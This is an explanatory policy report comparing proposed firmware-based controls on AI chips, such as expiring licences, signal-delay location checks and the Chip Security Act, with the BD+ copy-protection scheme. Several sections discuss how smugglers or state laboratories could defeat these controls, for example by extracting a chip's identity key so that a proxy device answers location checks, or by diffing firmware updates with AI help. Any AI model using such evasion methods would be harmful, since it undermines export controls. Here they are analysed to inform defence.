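AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres, present the same problem that BD+ tried to solve for Blu-ray players: how to restore security in hardware that someone else already owns. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators to China, but officials lose track of a chip once the exporter has shipped it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, the head of the leading chipmaker, Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

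Several researchers have proposed that AI chips enforce some of the rules themselves, using firmware that the maker can update when someone finds a flaw. The comparison between these proposals and BD+ is original to this report.

### Rules in the chip's firmware

In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers set out the general idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that leading AI chips already had many of the necessary features, such as the ability to reject firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Those features would need strengthening before anyone relied on them against a capable opponent with physical access to the chip.

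The same month, the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, in which Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) described two designs. In one, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. The other is a licence that runs out, which would work roughly like this:

1. The chip leaves the factory with an identity of its own and the licensing authority's public key.
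2. The authority signs a message that grants this chip a certain amount of use.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to an internal counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

The licence is only a short signed message, so the owner can deliver it to a chip that has no internet connection.

A more ambitious proposal, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would add a separate processor to monitor the accelerator and enclose the hardware in a case that protects it from tampering. The rules would be software, so one version might cap the computation in a training run, and a later one might test a model for dangerous abilities without revealing the model to the inspector. This is the proposal most like BD+, since the rules change while the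 hardware stays the same. But the software would be open source, so owners could read the rules, which BD+'s designers worked hard to prevent.

Checking a chip's location takes much less machinery. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

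d ≤ c × t / 2

The chip can be at most ct/2 from the server, where t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the server has to be fairly near the chip for the limit to be useful.

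*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. For export controls, knowing the country is usually enough.

### Congress and Nvidia choose reporting

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a check of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

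By early December the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July it was one of three chip bills that seemed likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, though much was still unsettled, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval the measures needed before the release of the full defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

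The Chip Security Act is much milder than the designs of 2024 and 2025. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit of the data centre. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

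The bill also states that it does not require anything that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes only establishes that the Act does not require them. A company could presumably still add one.

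Nvidia has meanwhile made its optional location-checking tool compulsory for some customers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated a location check based on signal delays and the chips' built-in security features. Nvidia presented the software to customers as an opt-in service for monitoring the health of their chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, the company made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the chips'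 identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

The industry has been less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking is infeasible.

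A feasible system may not be effective. The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It favours signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that such a system would cost a significant but manageable amount, produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also says that the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

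In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer argues against building location tracking because it would create new vulnerabilities and burden trusted American firms. He prefers better vetting of customers and closer supervision of resellers and cloud services. His concern about cloud services is a strong point, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would find the chip exactly where it should be.

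### A reason to accept new code

Each new BD+ program came on a disc that the owner wanted to watch, and the film stayed damaged unless the player ran the program, so no one had to persuade owners to install updates.

An AI chip does not depend on its maker in this way. Its owner supplies the work, often with software written in-house, and can keep using old firmware for as long as the chip runs. New versions of the chipmaker's programming tools may tempt some owners to update, but a smuggler can do without them. A tracking tool that only reports has the same weakness, since an owner who stops responding may be inspected but still has a working chip.

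An expiring licence would give the owner a reason to update, because the authority could refuse to renew it until the chip proved that it was running the latest firmware. If licences expire at evenly spread times, a chip that isn't updated will keep working after an update is released for half the licence term on average, and for the full term at most. With a 30-day licence, the average is 15 days.

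This works only while the licence check is sound. If the flaw lets an owner reset the counter or skip the check, the chip never needs another licence and the authority can no longer control it. Studios were better off in this respect, because even a thoroughly compromised player still needed the next disc.

Licences would also bring back the problem that owners of Samsung players had in 2007, when discs they had bought would not play. If the licensing service failed for three days and owners renewed their 30-day licences only on the last day, a tenth of all chips would stop, most of them belonging to honest customers. Longer licences or early renewal would reduce this risk, but would also let a chip with faulty firmware run longer.

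### Copied films and misused chips

Once someone had copied a film, the studio could not undo it. BD+ could only delay copying, by about eight weeks at best for new programs, but a film earns much of its money in those weeks.

A similar delay would be worth little on a chip. If an accelerator is useful for four years, eight weeks is less than 4 percent of its working life. On the other hand, a late repair is worth much more than it was for a film. A smuggler has to keep the chip out of compliance for as long as it runs, and an authority that regained control after a year would still deny the smuggler the other three. The damage depends roughly on

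number of chips × computing power of each × time out of control

and an update that reaches the chips can reduce the last of these.

However, some of what a chip produces is as permanent as a copied film. A company that trains a model on smuggled chips can copy the finished model to other computers, and disabling the chips afterwards will not undo the training. If training takes three months, a security fix in the fourth month comes too late for that model, but it can still stop the company from training another and limit how many copies of the first the company can run.

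### What an emulator can and cannot supply

The emulators that defeated BD+ ran on ordinary PCs and produced the same repaired film as a licensed player. An emulator of an AI accelerator would also produce the right answers, but far too slowly to be useful to a smuggler, who needs the real chip for its computing power.

This changes the attacker's costs. The work of defeating BD+ grew with the number of different programs, and the number of copies sold did not matter. For chips, the cost is roughly:

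E + a × N

*E* is the cost of finding a method, *N* is the number of chips, and *a* is the cost of applying the method to each chip. If the method needs only software, *a* is close to zero, and the attacker has a device-class compromise, which works on every chip of that model. If someone has to open and alter each chip, *a* may be substantial.

Even then it might not deter a smuggler. The chips in the Russian deal were worth about $37,500 each. If altering one cost $2,000, altering all 8,000 would cost $16 million, or about 5 percent of their value. To change the economics, a tamper-resistant case would have to make the work much slower or ruin a good share of the chips.

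Location checks are an exception because answering a signal takes almost no computing power. If someone extracted the secret key that proves a chip's identity, a small device in the permitted country could answer for a chip elsewhere. A location check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key, much as BD+ always depended on fixed keys in the player.

The checkers have advantages that a film studio lacked. A BD+ program got its random numbers from the player it was testing, whereas a landmark server can choose its own and measure the reply from outside. The server can repeat the test every day, and inspectors can visit a data centre, though nobody could have inspected players in millions of living rooms. Studios usually didn't know who owned a player, but CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several changes of owner.

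### Opponents with a state behind them

Small companies that sold copying software to the public broke BD+. Some buyers of smuggled accelerators may have help from a government, which has specialist laboratories and doesn't need to make a profit. They also have no reason to publish their method. The authority learned of a BD+ break when SlySoft announced it, but a state that had broken a chip could keep it secret for years, and no one else would know that a repair was needed.

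Aarne, Fist and Withers took this into account by distinguishing situations according to how hostile the chip's owner is. Firmware might be adequate for a cloud company that values its reputation and wants to keep buying chips. It is a much weaker safeguard against a military laboratory that obtained its chips illegally and never expects to buy from Nvidia again. The legal campaign against SlySoft at least closed the company's office in Antigua, but it would not close a foreign government's laboratory.

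The defenders have more to spend as well. The designers of BD+ aimed to add no more than a few cents to the price of a player. On a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, $100 of additional security hardware would be barely noticeable. That might pay for better key protection than Blu-ray players had, although nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack by a well-funded laboratory.

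### The power to update

Whoever can sign new firmware can change what the chips do. Someone who stole the signing key could remove the rules from every chip that accepted the key, or shut down data centres that had done nothing wrong. A government could do the same by ordering the chipmaker to sign an update. BD+ raised this worry on a smaller scale because it let a disc run native code on a player, and owners had to trust the studios not to abuse that ability.

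According to The American Bazaar, American calls for chip tracking have already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies asks whether such controls would preserve the world's trust in American technology. If they did not, foreign customers might turn to suppliers whose chips had no such controls, and the controls would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

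Open-source rules would be a partial remedy, because owners could see what an update did before installing it. Another would be to have the chip require signatures from several organisations, perhaps in different countries, so that no single thief or government could change the rules. But each additional signature would slow an urgent repair. The BD+ licensing procedure caused similar delays, because a studio had to wait for the manufacturer to confirm that someone had hacked its player.

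A system that only measures location avoids most of these dangers because it doesn't need the ability to disable a chip. CSET's researchers propose that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Does AI make the attacker's work cheaper?

Giving every master its own BD+ program made sense only if each program took attackers real effort to defeat. AI now makes it easier to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, which is an important part of that effort.

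TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reported in October 2026 on a series of projects that rebuilt the source code of old video games. One developer used 17 AI agents to reconstruct a playable *Call of Duty* game from 2009. Many of these projects aim for "matching" code, which compiles to a file byte-for-byte identical to the original. An agent can therefore test its own work and keep trying for hours unsupervised. TechSpot also notes that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games, and that AI was largely finishing the job.

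Starting from nothing is harder. In GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a developer describes using an AI agent to decompile a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, after a year of studying the method and building tools for it. The project produced matching code for 51 percent of the game, whose functions are unusually large. An earlier version of the developer's system had matched 74 percent of a set of test functions.

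AI may also let more people do this work. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), novices and experts analysed programs with and without a language model. With its help, the novices understood the programs about as well as the experts, who gained little from it. The experiment used older models than the game projects of autumn 2026 did, so experts may gain more today.

BD+ would have suited these agents well, because a licensed player running a disc's program produced the correct repair table, and an attacker could compare an emulator's table with it byte by byte. The Doom9 volunteers fell behind partly because each new check took so much patient work, much of which an agent could now do. SlySoft needed about five days for a typical disc in 2009. If AI had cut this to half a day, the film would have been protected for less than 1 percent of an eight-week sales window,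 instead of 9 percent. No one is known to have tried AI agents on BD+, so the half-day figure is only an illustration.

The effect on chips depends on what protects them. Firmware that relies only on being confusing to read will protect a chip for less time than it used to. Updates could also help attackers, who can compare the old firmware with the new to find the flaw the maker just repaired. If AI shortens that comparison from weeks to hours, chips still running the old firmware are open to attack almost as soon as the update appears, which is an argument for short licences.

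Chipmakers can use the same tools to find their own mistakes before a chip goes on sale. They also have defences that decompilation does not defeat. An AI agent cannot analyse firmware that nobody has extracted from the chip, and reading the code that checks a signature does not reveal the private key that made it. AI analysis also does little to reduce the cost of opening thousands of chips by hand. AI therefore weakens BD+'s approach of issuing new, disguised programs much more than it weakens well-protected keys and tamper-resistant hardware.
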